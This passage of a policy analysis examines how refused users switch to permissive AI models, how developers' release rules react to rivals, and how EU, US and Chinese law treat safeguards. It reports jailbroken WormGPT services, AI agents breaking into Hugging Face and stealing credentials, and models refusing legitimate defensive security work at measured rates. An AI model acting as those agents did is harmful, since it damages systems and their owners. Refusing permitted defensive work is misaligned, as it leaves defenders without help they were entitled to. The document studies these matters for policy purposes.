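Less experienced offenders can pay someone else to find a permissive model. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots that criminals were selling under the name WormGPT. One ran on xAI's Grok and the other on a model from Mistral, and the sellers had jailbroken them by adding instructions to ignore the usual rules. Such services make it easier for an unskilled user to meet the third condition, finding and running a permissive model, though the buyer has to trust a criminal with their money and plans.

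### Misuse that nobody records

These reports can't show what share of refused users switch, because the companies that write them see only their own services. Suppose 100 attackers try a strict provider and get refused. Sixty download another model, ten give up and 30 keep trying until the provider catches them. The provider can publish detailed reports on the 30 who stayed. The other 70 appear in its records only as inactive accounts, so it can't tell who switched and who gave up.

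A model running on someone's own computer sends its developer no record of its use. Even the victim of an attack may not be able to tell which model the attacker used. When Hugging Face first described a break-in to its systems in July 2026, it had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but still didn't know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one.

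Strict providers are therefore overrepresented in the public record. Anthropic's misuse reports up to August 2026 show that some people still try to use Claude for cyberattacks and biological misuse, but they don't show that most attackers prefer Claude. Providers also have a reason to publish cases in which their monitoring worked. The lack of recorded attacks with privately run models doesn't show whether such attacks are rare or common, because the published reports would look much the same either way.

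Services that offer many companies' models through one account could provide better data, because they could count how often a user sends a refused request to a second model. Ordinary customers of these services already use permissive models heavily. Hall cites a Mozilla report which found that seven of the ten most-used models on one such service, OpenRouter, were Chinese open-weight models in August 2026. Their low price is one attraction. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who chose a service built for switching, so they are probably more willing to switch than other people. But someone who already uses an open-weight model for harmless work has a familiar alternative when a stricter model refuses.

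### Hugging Face after the break-in

The best-documented case of a refused user changing models involves a defender responding to the July break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in began with a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in how the company processed uploads. AI agents acting without human direction then stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Investigators wanted to use AI to reconstruct what the agents had done.

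The team first tried hosted commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large quantities of real attack commands and exploit code. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI analysis let the team do in hours what would usually take days.

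On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The attacker was therefore neither a criminal with a jailbreak nor a user of a permissive public model. OpenAI's technical report says that the models were running without the cyber safeguards it uses in its products, and that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype for internal use only. Refusals by publicly available models, whether strict or permissive, affected the investigation but not the attack.

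The case shows that a capable user can switch quickly and effectively. It is weaker evidence about the isolated beginner whom refusals are supposed to stop, because few organisations are better prepared than Hugging Face to run an open-weight model. It had the engineers and the machines, and it distributes such models on its own website. The investigators also had no need to conceal what they were doing.

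Hugging Face had another reason to switch besides the refusals. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own systems, so the attacker's data and the stolen credentials stayed there. A company might prefer this for sensitive work even if the hosted models had agreed to help.

### How often models refuse defenders

Hugging Face was not the first defender to have this problem. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose. The models refused 12.2% of them overall, but the rate was much higher for some of the most important work:

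| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses before an attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues also counted as refusals any answers that deflected the question or gave only generic advice, so their 43.8% refusal rate for hardening requests includes more than flat refusals. They tested models from 2024, and the exact rates may not apply to current ones. Those models never refused log analysis, which Hugging Face later tried to do, but Hugging Face's logs contained live exploit code, and hosted models in 2026 probably had stricter cyber filters.

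The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which defenders said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of requests without such a statement. Removing the statements of authorisation from the same requests lowered the refusal rate to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, which often include them. The attackers in Anthropic's and Google's reports did tell similar stories, so a model that accepted them without question would be easier to misuse.

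Refusal rates also varied by model, which makes switching worthwhile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. If the three refused independently, all of them would refuse only about one request in 760. They tend to refuse similar requests, so the true rate must be higher, but a defender who is refused would still often benefit from trying a second model, as would an attacker who sent the same request.

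### The cost of losing defenders

Refusals delay defenders, and that delay is harder to justify if attackers switch to another provider. Suppose 1,000 people ask a strict model about the same software flaw, and ten of them are attackers. A model that refuses everyone turns away 990 defenders. If three of the attackers then give up, the refusals have prevented up to three attacks. If nine go elsewhere, the refusals have prevented at most one.

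David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, concluded from the Hugging Face case that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also mentioned a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused. SiliconANGLE notes that this is one user's account, not a benchmark.

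Sacks's argument, like Stoica's, holds only for tasks on which the open-weight model is as good as the one that refused. It also depends on attackers finding the open-weight model instead of giving up after a refusal. Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Defenders can switch too, which limits what they lose. Hugging Face lost some time but completed its investigation. If everyone could switch easily, refusals would achieve very little but also do little damage. The worst situation is one in which only attackers can switch. Campbell and colleagues expect something like this, because an attacker can pick any model or train away its refusals, while a defender inside an organisation must usually use standard, safety-trained models. A small company under attack may also lack the hardware to run a large open-weight model.

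### Vetted access for defenders

Developers' main response is vetted access, in which the provider checks in advance who a customer is and what work they do, then relaxes some safeguards for them. After the break-in, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its "trusted access program". According to The Record, the program lets Hugging Face use OpenAI's best models without the restrictive filters.

Campbell and colleagues' findings are a good argument for this approach. A provider that has checked a company's identity and can monitor its account doesn't have to rely on the wording of a request or on a user's claim to be authorised. It can then be strict with unknown users while losing fewer defenders to other providers.

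But defenders have to enrol before they need help, and Hugging Face joined only after its emergency. Hanna Foerster, the Cambridge doctoral student, told Hall that some providers give special access to people who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, wants broad access to AI for "every defender, everywhere", which would be hard to reconcile with careful checks on each applicant. Approved accounts would also be worth stealing, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were collecting credentials.

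Vetted access reduces the harm that refusals do to defenders, but it doesn't make it harder for attackers to switch providers. Defenders with vetted access also still have to send sensitive data to another company. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident.

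## How developers' release rules respond to a more permissive rival

A strict developer has to decide whether its safeguards are still worth keeping when the users it refuses can turn to a rival. Safeguards take computing power, irritate paying customers and turn away some defenders, and they prevent less harm once a rival has released an equally capable model without them. Several companies' release policies include rules for this situation.

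These rules depend on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what already available models and tools allow. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a new model, and 90 of them could and would get the same help from a rival's model otherwise. Releasing the new model without safeguards then helps ten more people. The developer may decide that ten people don't justify expensive safeguards, even though its model is just as dangerous as it would be without the rival.

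A developer with an absolute rule withholds any model that can do a certain amount of harm, whatever else is available. A developer with a relative rule first considers what others have released. Relative rules can add to the damage a permissive developer does. If Alpha, in the earlier example, dropped its safeguards because Gamma had none, the floor would rise from 70 to 90 for an attacker with $50. Alpha would be misapplying the idea of marginal risk, because Gamma's model is less capable than Alpha's, but Alpha itself would decide whether the two were comparable.

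### The American companies and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most detailed clause. OpenAI commits to certain safeguards before it releases a model with specified dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

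The last condition allows a large reduction in protection. If the rival were Grok 4.5, which has an estimated jailbreak cost of $58, OpenAI could let its own model's cost fall from over $14,000 to $100 and still have the more protective model. The check on this is the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar clause. If a rival passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, since its model would add little risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried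 on, the least careful would set the pace.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says that Google's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt them too.

Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* set risk thresholds that depended on what other tools could already do. It reserved its strictest measure, halting development, for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome and whose risk Meta couldn't reduce. A second model with the same ability would not meet that threshold. Under a lower tier, Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards such an outcome, but it considered only outcomes that people couldn't already bring about with existing tools.

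xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 used a fixed number instead. To release a model, xAI wanted it to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. A rival's release doesn't change that number. But a fixed number is only as strict as the test behind it, and FAR.AI had little trouble finding universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5.

No company seems to have announced that it lowered a safeguard under one of these clauses. OpenAI's conditions require an announcement, so the lack of one is fairly good evidence that it hasn't done so. The lack of an announcement is much weaker evidence about a threshold like Meta's, which loosens automatically when a rival releases a comparable model and leaves the company nothing to announce. The closest case is probably Anthropic's rewriting of its policy, although Anthropic changed its commitments instead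 of using the exception it had written.

Recent decisions, however, have mostly favored caution. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, notes that OpenAI paused the training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. Both did so while permissive open-weight models were freely available. Pausing for some weeks is a small sacrifice, though, compared with running expensive safeguards for years while competing with a rival that has none.

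### DeepSeek's policy, step by step

DeepSeek has based its release rules mainly on a comparison with rivals. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, meaning risks of harm on a very large scale. The file was gone from its website by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report based on copies other people had saved. It is unclear why DeepSeek took the file down, or whether it is applying the rules, is revising them or has dropped them.

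DeepSeek's policy opens with a commitment to open weights. The company argues that they speed up research, let outsiders check how a model behaves, keep users' data on their own machines and reduce dependence on any single provider. According to 赵 (2026) in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, DeepSeek says it aims to manage the risks of releasing weights while keeping these benefits.

DeepSeek's evaluators start with four risk domains:

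- **Cyberattack**, chiefly the ability to carry out attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risk**, where a model might make it easier to design, obtain, spread or use a weapon.
- **Harmful manipulation**, meaning the persuasion or deception of large populations or of people who make important decisions.
- **Loss of control**, where people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

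In each domain, they assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given release channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. DeepSeek distinguishes a model that is only able to deceive from one that also tends to.

That distinction makes sense for loss of control but is less useful for misuse of downloadable weights. A trained refusal is a tendency, and the person who downloads the model can train it away.

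DeepSeek assesses its hosted service and its downloadable weights separately. If it plans to release a model as open weights, it tests that model without the hosted service's guardrails. This is better than testing only the hosted version, because R1's results were very different with and without DeepSeek's filter. But as described, the test leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so evaluators would also need to use jailbreaks or retrain a copy to find out what a determined user could get from the model.

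DeepSeek next compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading models available only as hosted services. It compares them separately in each domain rather than by overall ranking, because a model that is mediocre on average may still be the most dangerous one in biology. DeepSeek then uses the results to place the model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Capability in the domain | Conditions for releasing the weights |
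|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, safeguards, testing without guardrails, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

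For L2, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and it must consider releasing the model in stages (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* confirms that the committee must approve both L2 and L3 weights.

In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek checks whether the model comes too close to an outcome it considers unacceptable regardless of what its rivals have done. The company takes its red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. There are five kinds of red line across the four domains, and each depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do.

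The evaluators then estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and record how uncertain they are. They also record the release's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek doesn't go ahead. It can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

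DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases, according to ChinaTechNews. But the committee gives final approval, and its members are mostly or entirely employees, some from the teams whose product is awaiting release.

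DeepSeek's own V4 Pro shows how the tiers might work. Concordia AI found the August version less capable than the best open-weight model in every area it tested. That would make V4 Pro L1, at least in cyberattack and in chemical and biological risk, so DeepSeek could release its weights after the ordinary assessment, even though the model's safeguards often failed under jailbreaks.

### Six releases under a relative rule

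Now suppose that three developers, Delta, Epsilon and Zeta, all follow a relative rule like DeepSeek's. In one risk domain, the strongest open-weight model has a capability of 60 and the leading closed model has 90. The closed model improves by one point a month. Every two months, one of the three developers finishes an open-weight model five points better than the strongest one available. That developer's committee decides that the five points add little risk and approves the release.

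| Month | Developer | New model | Strongest open-weight model before | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Delta | 65 | 60 | 92 | L2 |
| 4 | Epsilon | 70 | 65 | 94 | L2 |
| 6 | Zeta | 75 | 70 | 96 | L2 |
| 8 | Delta | 80 | 75 | 98 | L2 |
| 10 | Epsilon | 85 | 80 | 100 | L2 |
| 12 | Zeta | 90 | 85 | 102 | L2 |

No developer has broken a rule, and no release added more than five points, but the strongest open-weight model has gone from 60 to 90 in a year. The minimum capability available to anyone able to run these models has risen with it. A model at 90 would have been L3 at the start of the year but is L2 by month 12, because the closed developers have moved ahead.

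Each approved model also makes the next decision easier. Suppose Delta has an unreleased model at 68. In month 3 the model is L2 and needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval, but in month 5, after Epsilon's release, it is L1 and needs neither.

Something similar could have happened in July 2026 if a developer had applied DeepSeek's tiers using ExploitBench alone. On 15 July, an open-weight model scoring 30% would have been L2, because the score it had to exceed was GLM-5.2's 24%. The next day, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 32%, and the 30% model would have become L1.

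This can happen even if the three developers follow different rules and not all of them are careless, because the reference is the strongest open-weight model from any developer. If a fourth company with no release policy published a model at 80 in month 1, every model below 80 would immediately become L1 for Delta, Epsilon and Zeta. The most permissive developer would then have both raised the floor and lowered the requirements for the other three.

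Small increases in risk can also add up to a large one. If each of the six releases raised the chance of a serious attack by 10% over its previous level, the chance would be 77% higher after a year, but a committee that looked only at its own release would see only a 10% increase.

### What the red lines can stop

The red-line analysis is meant to prevent this kind of drift. Suppose all three developers set the red line at 80. Delta's month-8 model reaches it, so Delta has to hold back the weights. Epsilon and Zeta face the same limit, so the strongest open-weight model stays at 75 however far ahead the closed models get.

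This works only while every developer with a good enough model respects the red line. If Zeta ignores it and releases a model at 85, Delta's model at 80 becomes L1. DeepSeek's policy requires a red-line analysis only for L2 and L3, so Zeta's breach would remove the absolute limit for every developer with a weaker model. Delta could release a model that had failed the analysis a month earlier, without having to repeat the analysis.

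DeepSeek's general rule against releasing a model with unacceptable remaining risk might still prevent release in such a case. But the evaluators would have to judge the model's risk unacceptable even though a more capable model was already available to everyone. If they gave most weight to how much risk the new model would add, they would probably approve it.

Measuring the cumulative contribution is a better safeguard against gradual drift. If Zeta's evaluators compared its month-12 model with what was available a year earlier, they would see 30 points of added capability instead of five. DeepSeek requires its evaluators to record both contributions, which is more than a simple relative rule would require. The committee decides how much weight to give each.

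Two changes would make the rules harder to erode. DeepSeek could run the red-line analysis on every model above a fixed level of capability, including those in L1. It could also keep the same reference models for a year instead of replacing them after each release. Either change would put DeepSeek at a disadvantage if its competitors didn't follow, because it might have to withhold a model weaker than one users could already download from somebody else. A limit agreed between companies would reduce that disadvantage.

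A red line also has to be clear enough that a committee can't argue its way past it. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, as ChinaTechNews points out, and does not promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses. One good reason to avoid a single number is that an exploit-writing model becomes less dangerous once defenders have fixed the flaws it can find, and a benchmark score wouldn't reflect that. But outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished margin is large or shrinks from one release to the next.

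DeepSeek promises that each model card, the document that accompanies a release, will list the risk domains covered, summarise the test results and give the reasons for the release decision. If the company keeps this promise, outside researchers could compare its reasons across releases and notice if it justified each more dangerous model by pointing to the one before it.

### The case for relative rules

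The best defence of relative rules is that withholding what is already available protects no one. If anyone can download a model at 80, a developer that withholds its own model at 75 prevents no harm that people could do equally well with the first. Withholding the model does deprive defenders and researchers of another option, and the developer may lose customers to a less careful company. An absolute rule followed by only some developers could therefore leave more people using permissive models.

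This argument holds for a fully equivalent substitute. But the substitute has to be available to the same users, and capability scores don't measure availability.

Suppose a developer has a model slightly weaker than Kimi K3 that runs on one ordinary workstation instead of 64 specialised chips. Under DeepSeek's tiers it would be L1, because a stronger open-weight model exists. The new model adds nothing for an attacker who can afford 64 chips, but it could raise the floor from 40 to 75 for someone with only a workstation. A relative rule that compares only capability doesn't account for this difference. DeepSeek could correct this by comparing its model with the strongest one that runs on similar hardware.

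A developer's response to a rival may also be harder to reverse than the weakness that prompted it. If a developer released weights because a rival's hosted model had a poor filter, the rival might soon improve the filter, but the weights would stay available. DeepSeek handles this fairly well for L1 and L2, because its lower reference group contains only models that people can already download. OpenAI's clause mostly concerns safeguards on its hosted models, which it could later restore. In both cases, a mistake would be less harmful than in the example of released weights.

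When a developer estimates its marginal contribution, it should also count the later releases that its own will make easier. In the six-release example, Delta's first model added only five points, but Epsilon's committee then judged the next model against it. If Delta had held back, Epsilon's model at 70 would have been ten points above the strongest open-weight model, and its committee might have hesitated. Delta can't know what Epsilon would have done, but it would underestimate its contribution if it assumed that nobody would react.

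Relative rules do give developers who want to keep releasing weights a useful incentive to reduce their models' dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek assigns tiers by domain, so it can get a model into a lower tier by reducing only its ability in the dangerous domain. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced they would reduce the cyberattack capability of their advanced models for similar reasons, as Moonshot had done with K3.1 Pro. A developer that succeeds can release a useful model without increasing the cyberattack capability available to everyone.

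For a hosted model with good safeguards, an absolute rule still seems better. A developer can keep its filters running at modest cost while a permissive rival exists, and they still protect against misuse by people who don't switch and misuse that requires tasks the rival can't do. For open weights, a relative rule is easier to defend once an equivalent model can be downloaded, provided the developer also has a fixed limit that applies no matter what others release.

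### How often Chinese developers publish safety tests

Outsiders can check how a developer uses these rules only if the developer publishes evidence before release. SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm, examined 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The developers had published safety-test results by launch for only nine of the models (1.1%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

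| Published safety information | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Test results for the specific model, by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Test results for the specific model, at any time | 31 | 3.6% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

SemiAnalysis counted a release among the nine if the company had published a test result for that version of the model, for instance on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy or refusals. This is less demanding than a published risk assessment, which some reports say all nine had. According to Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, only four of the nine launch-time publications covered the model's behaviour, and only three documents included tests of its capability for cyberattacks or biological harm. The GLM-5.3 document came closest to a proper assessment of those dangers.

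The count doesn't show that Chinese companies skip testing, since they may test privately. It also gives a small variant of an old model the same weight as a new flagship. A company could reasonably publish nothing about a weak model released in 2021, so the 1.1% figure probably makes the companies look more silent about important models than they were. But 93% of releases of reasoning models, which are mostly recent and capable, had no published results either. SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese developers, so the count doesn't show how American ones compare.

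For another 16 models, the companies published results a median of 42 days after launch, and at most 349 days after. If a model's weights are downloadable, a 42-day delay means people learn about a dangerous capability six weeks after anyone could first have made a permanent copy.

DeepSeek can apply its tiers without published results, because it can download its rivals' open-weight models and test them itself. But the lack of published results makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether DeepSeek has put a model in the right tier, and for other developers to see what their competitors are doing.

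## National and European law and its reach over permissive developers

A developer's release rules bind only that developer, and only until it changes them, while a law can also bind companies that would rather have no safeguards. But to raise the minimum level of protection everywhere, a law would have to require safeguards against serious misuse, apply to developers abroad, and deal with weights that people have already downloaded. As of December 2026, no major jurisdiction's law does all of this.

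| | Does it require safeguards against serious misuse? | Does it reach foreign developers? | Does it reach downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, for the most capable models | Yes, if they offer the model in the EU | Regulators can order a withdrawal but can't retrieve copies |
| California and New York | No, but large developers must publish a safety plan and follow it | In principle, above certain size thresholds | No |
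| China | Yes, for public services in China, but mainly against political and discriminatory content | Regulators can have foreign services blocked | No |

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has the strongest rules of the three. It places light duties on developers of all general-purpose models and heavier ones on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it (including by attacking it), assess and reduce its systemic risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these systemic risks, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control.

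Developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open licence are exempt from some of the documentation that other developers must give regulators and business customers. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so a company can't avoid Article 55 by publishing the weights.

A company might still avoid the Act's presumption of systemic risk by training efficiently. The presumption applies when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this total as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens (words or parts of words). DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. R1 nearly matched o1 on several tests, yet the presumption would not have applied to it. The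 Commission can designate a smaller model because of its capabilities or reach, but it has to notice the model first, and by then people may have downloaded the weights.

The Act applies to any developer that offers a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A foreign developer of a model with systemic risk must also appoint a representative in the EU. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a start-up with an annual turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine is 15% of turnover. Collecting a fine from a company with no staff or assets in Europe would be difficult. Losing European business customers is a more credible threat, but it matters little to a developer that gives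 its weights away for publicity.

According to the European Commission, the AI Office can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. After a withdrawal, the developer would have to stop distributing the weights, and European companies would probably stop using them. The withdrawal would not delete the copies on people's own machines.

The Act also does little about people who strip out a model's refusals. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The threshold makes sense for the thousands of businesses that adapt models for harmless purposes, but it means the person who makes the most permissive version of a model usually has no duties as its developer.

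For models released before August 2025, including R1, developers have extra time to comply, until August 2027.

The AI Office intends to discuss shortcomings with developers, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues, before using its formal powers. It may not have the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

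### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but doesn't define how much reduction is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, adds some detail. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show this another way.

In the Code's safety chapter, signatories commit to writing a safety framework, identifying and measuring each systemic risk, and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they release a model. The chapter lists possible safeguards, including training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, removing material from the training data, and withholding the weights at first. The safeguards must withstand jailbreaks and retraining and suit how the developer releases the model.

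That last requirement is hard to meet with open weights. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that people could reverse "unlearning", a technique meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples. A developer who took the Code literally would have to filter the training data, which seems harder to reverse, or withhold the weights of a dangerous model.

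Signatories to the Code write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the AI Office can challenge criteria it finds too weak. The Code does not set a maximum compliance rate or a minimum jailbreak cost, so the lowest level of protection in Europe depends on what the office will accept. The office has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

The Code restricts comparisons with models already on the market more than some companies' policies do. A signatory can do a lighter assessment if its new model is at least as safe as a reference model, but it must know the reference model well and have no reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. It couldn't use Kimi K3 as a reference just because anyone can download it. OpenAI's policy, by contrast, allows the company to lower its safeguards in response to a rival's unsafe release. A signatory with such a policy would have to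 reconcile it with the Code.

Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission, whose August 2025 list included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused, and none of the leading Chinese developers were on the list. Signing also doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. xAI had signed almost a year before FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would cost an attacker $58.

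Europe's rules could nonetheless help people elsewhere, and more so with open weights than with hosted models. A developer can apply a stricter filter only to European users of its hosted service. But everyone usually downloads the same open weights, so if a developer filters its training data to satisfy the AI Office, a user in Brazil gets the safer model too. The developer could instead exclude Europeans in its licence, as Meta did with some Llama models, though a licence doesn't stop anyone from downloading the weights.

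### California, New York and the duty to publish

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

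New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could have broken that rule by having weak safeguards, regardless of what it had promised. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill. The final law dropped the ban and largely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

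A duty to publish a safety plan doesn't set a minimum level of refusal, because each developer decides what to promise in its plan. Suppose Alpha promises that a universal jailbreak will cost an attacker at least $10,000, and Gamma promises only that its model will refuse openly harmful requests. Both comply with the law if they keep their promises. The law also gives both companies a reason to promise less, because Alpha would be in breach if the cost of a universal jailbreak fell to $8,000, even though its model would still be far harder to misuse than Gamma's.

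Publication may still put some pressure on the weaker company. Journalists, customers and insurers can compare the two plans, and Varian's analysis suggests that a developer is more likely to match its rivals' safeguards if it can see them. The law also makes it risky to advertise safeguards that don't exist. These effects are strongest for companies that care about their reputation with large customers, and those companies tend to be fairly strict already.

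SB 53 handles marginal risk well. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't disregard a danger because a rival's AI model gives the same answer, though it can disregard information that is already in a textbook.

Neither state limits its law to American companies, but the thresholds exclude many of the developers that matter here. By the same rule of thumb, DeepSeek trained R1 with about a thirtieth of SB 53's compute threshold. Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue threshold, but a start-up below it could release an equally capable model without having to publish a framework. Neither law gives the state a way to recall weights, and neither treats someone who cheaply retrains a downloaded copy as a developer.

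### The federal position

Congress has not passed a law requiring safeguards on AI models, but the bills before it have become much stronger during 2026. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also have overridden state laws, but would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

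A duty of care would fix the main weakness of the state laws. A court could ask whether Gamma's safeguards were reasonable, not just whether Gamma had kept its promises, and could use the safeguards of Gamma's competitors as evidence of what was reasonable. That would put more pressure on the most permissive companies than on the strict ones.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills that had been proposed by December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each release, which Hashim and colleagues see as formalising what the Trump administration already does in practice. The White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has also given frontier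 developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

These measures would work best against weakly protected American models such as Grok 4.5. The government could forbid American companies to host a Chinese open-weight model or build products on it, but that would inconvenience ordinary businesses, including defenders such as Hugging Face, more than an attacker running a copy on a rented machine.

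The federal government has also used export controls on AI models, though on those of a strict developer. A weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre lists the US Commerce Department's decision to revoke an export-control order on Anthropic's core models among the news of early July 2026. Keeping Claude from foreign customers would not have raised the minimum level of protection against attackers, because they could still have used any more permissive model.

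### The refusals that China already requires

China is the only one of these jurisdictions that tests for a minimum refusal rate, although it is often described as the source of permissive models. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, prohibit output that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent or obscene, among other things. If a service produces illegal content, its provider must stop that output, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the incident. Services able to influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment.

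TC260-003, a technical document published in February 2024, explains how to test a service. The provider compiles at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Testers pick at least 300 at random from each set. The service must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced TC260-003 in November 2025 and kept the same basic approach.

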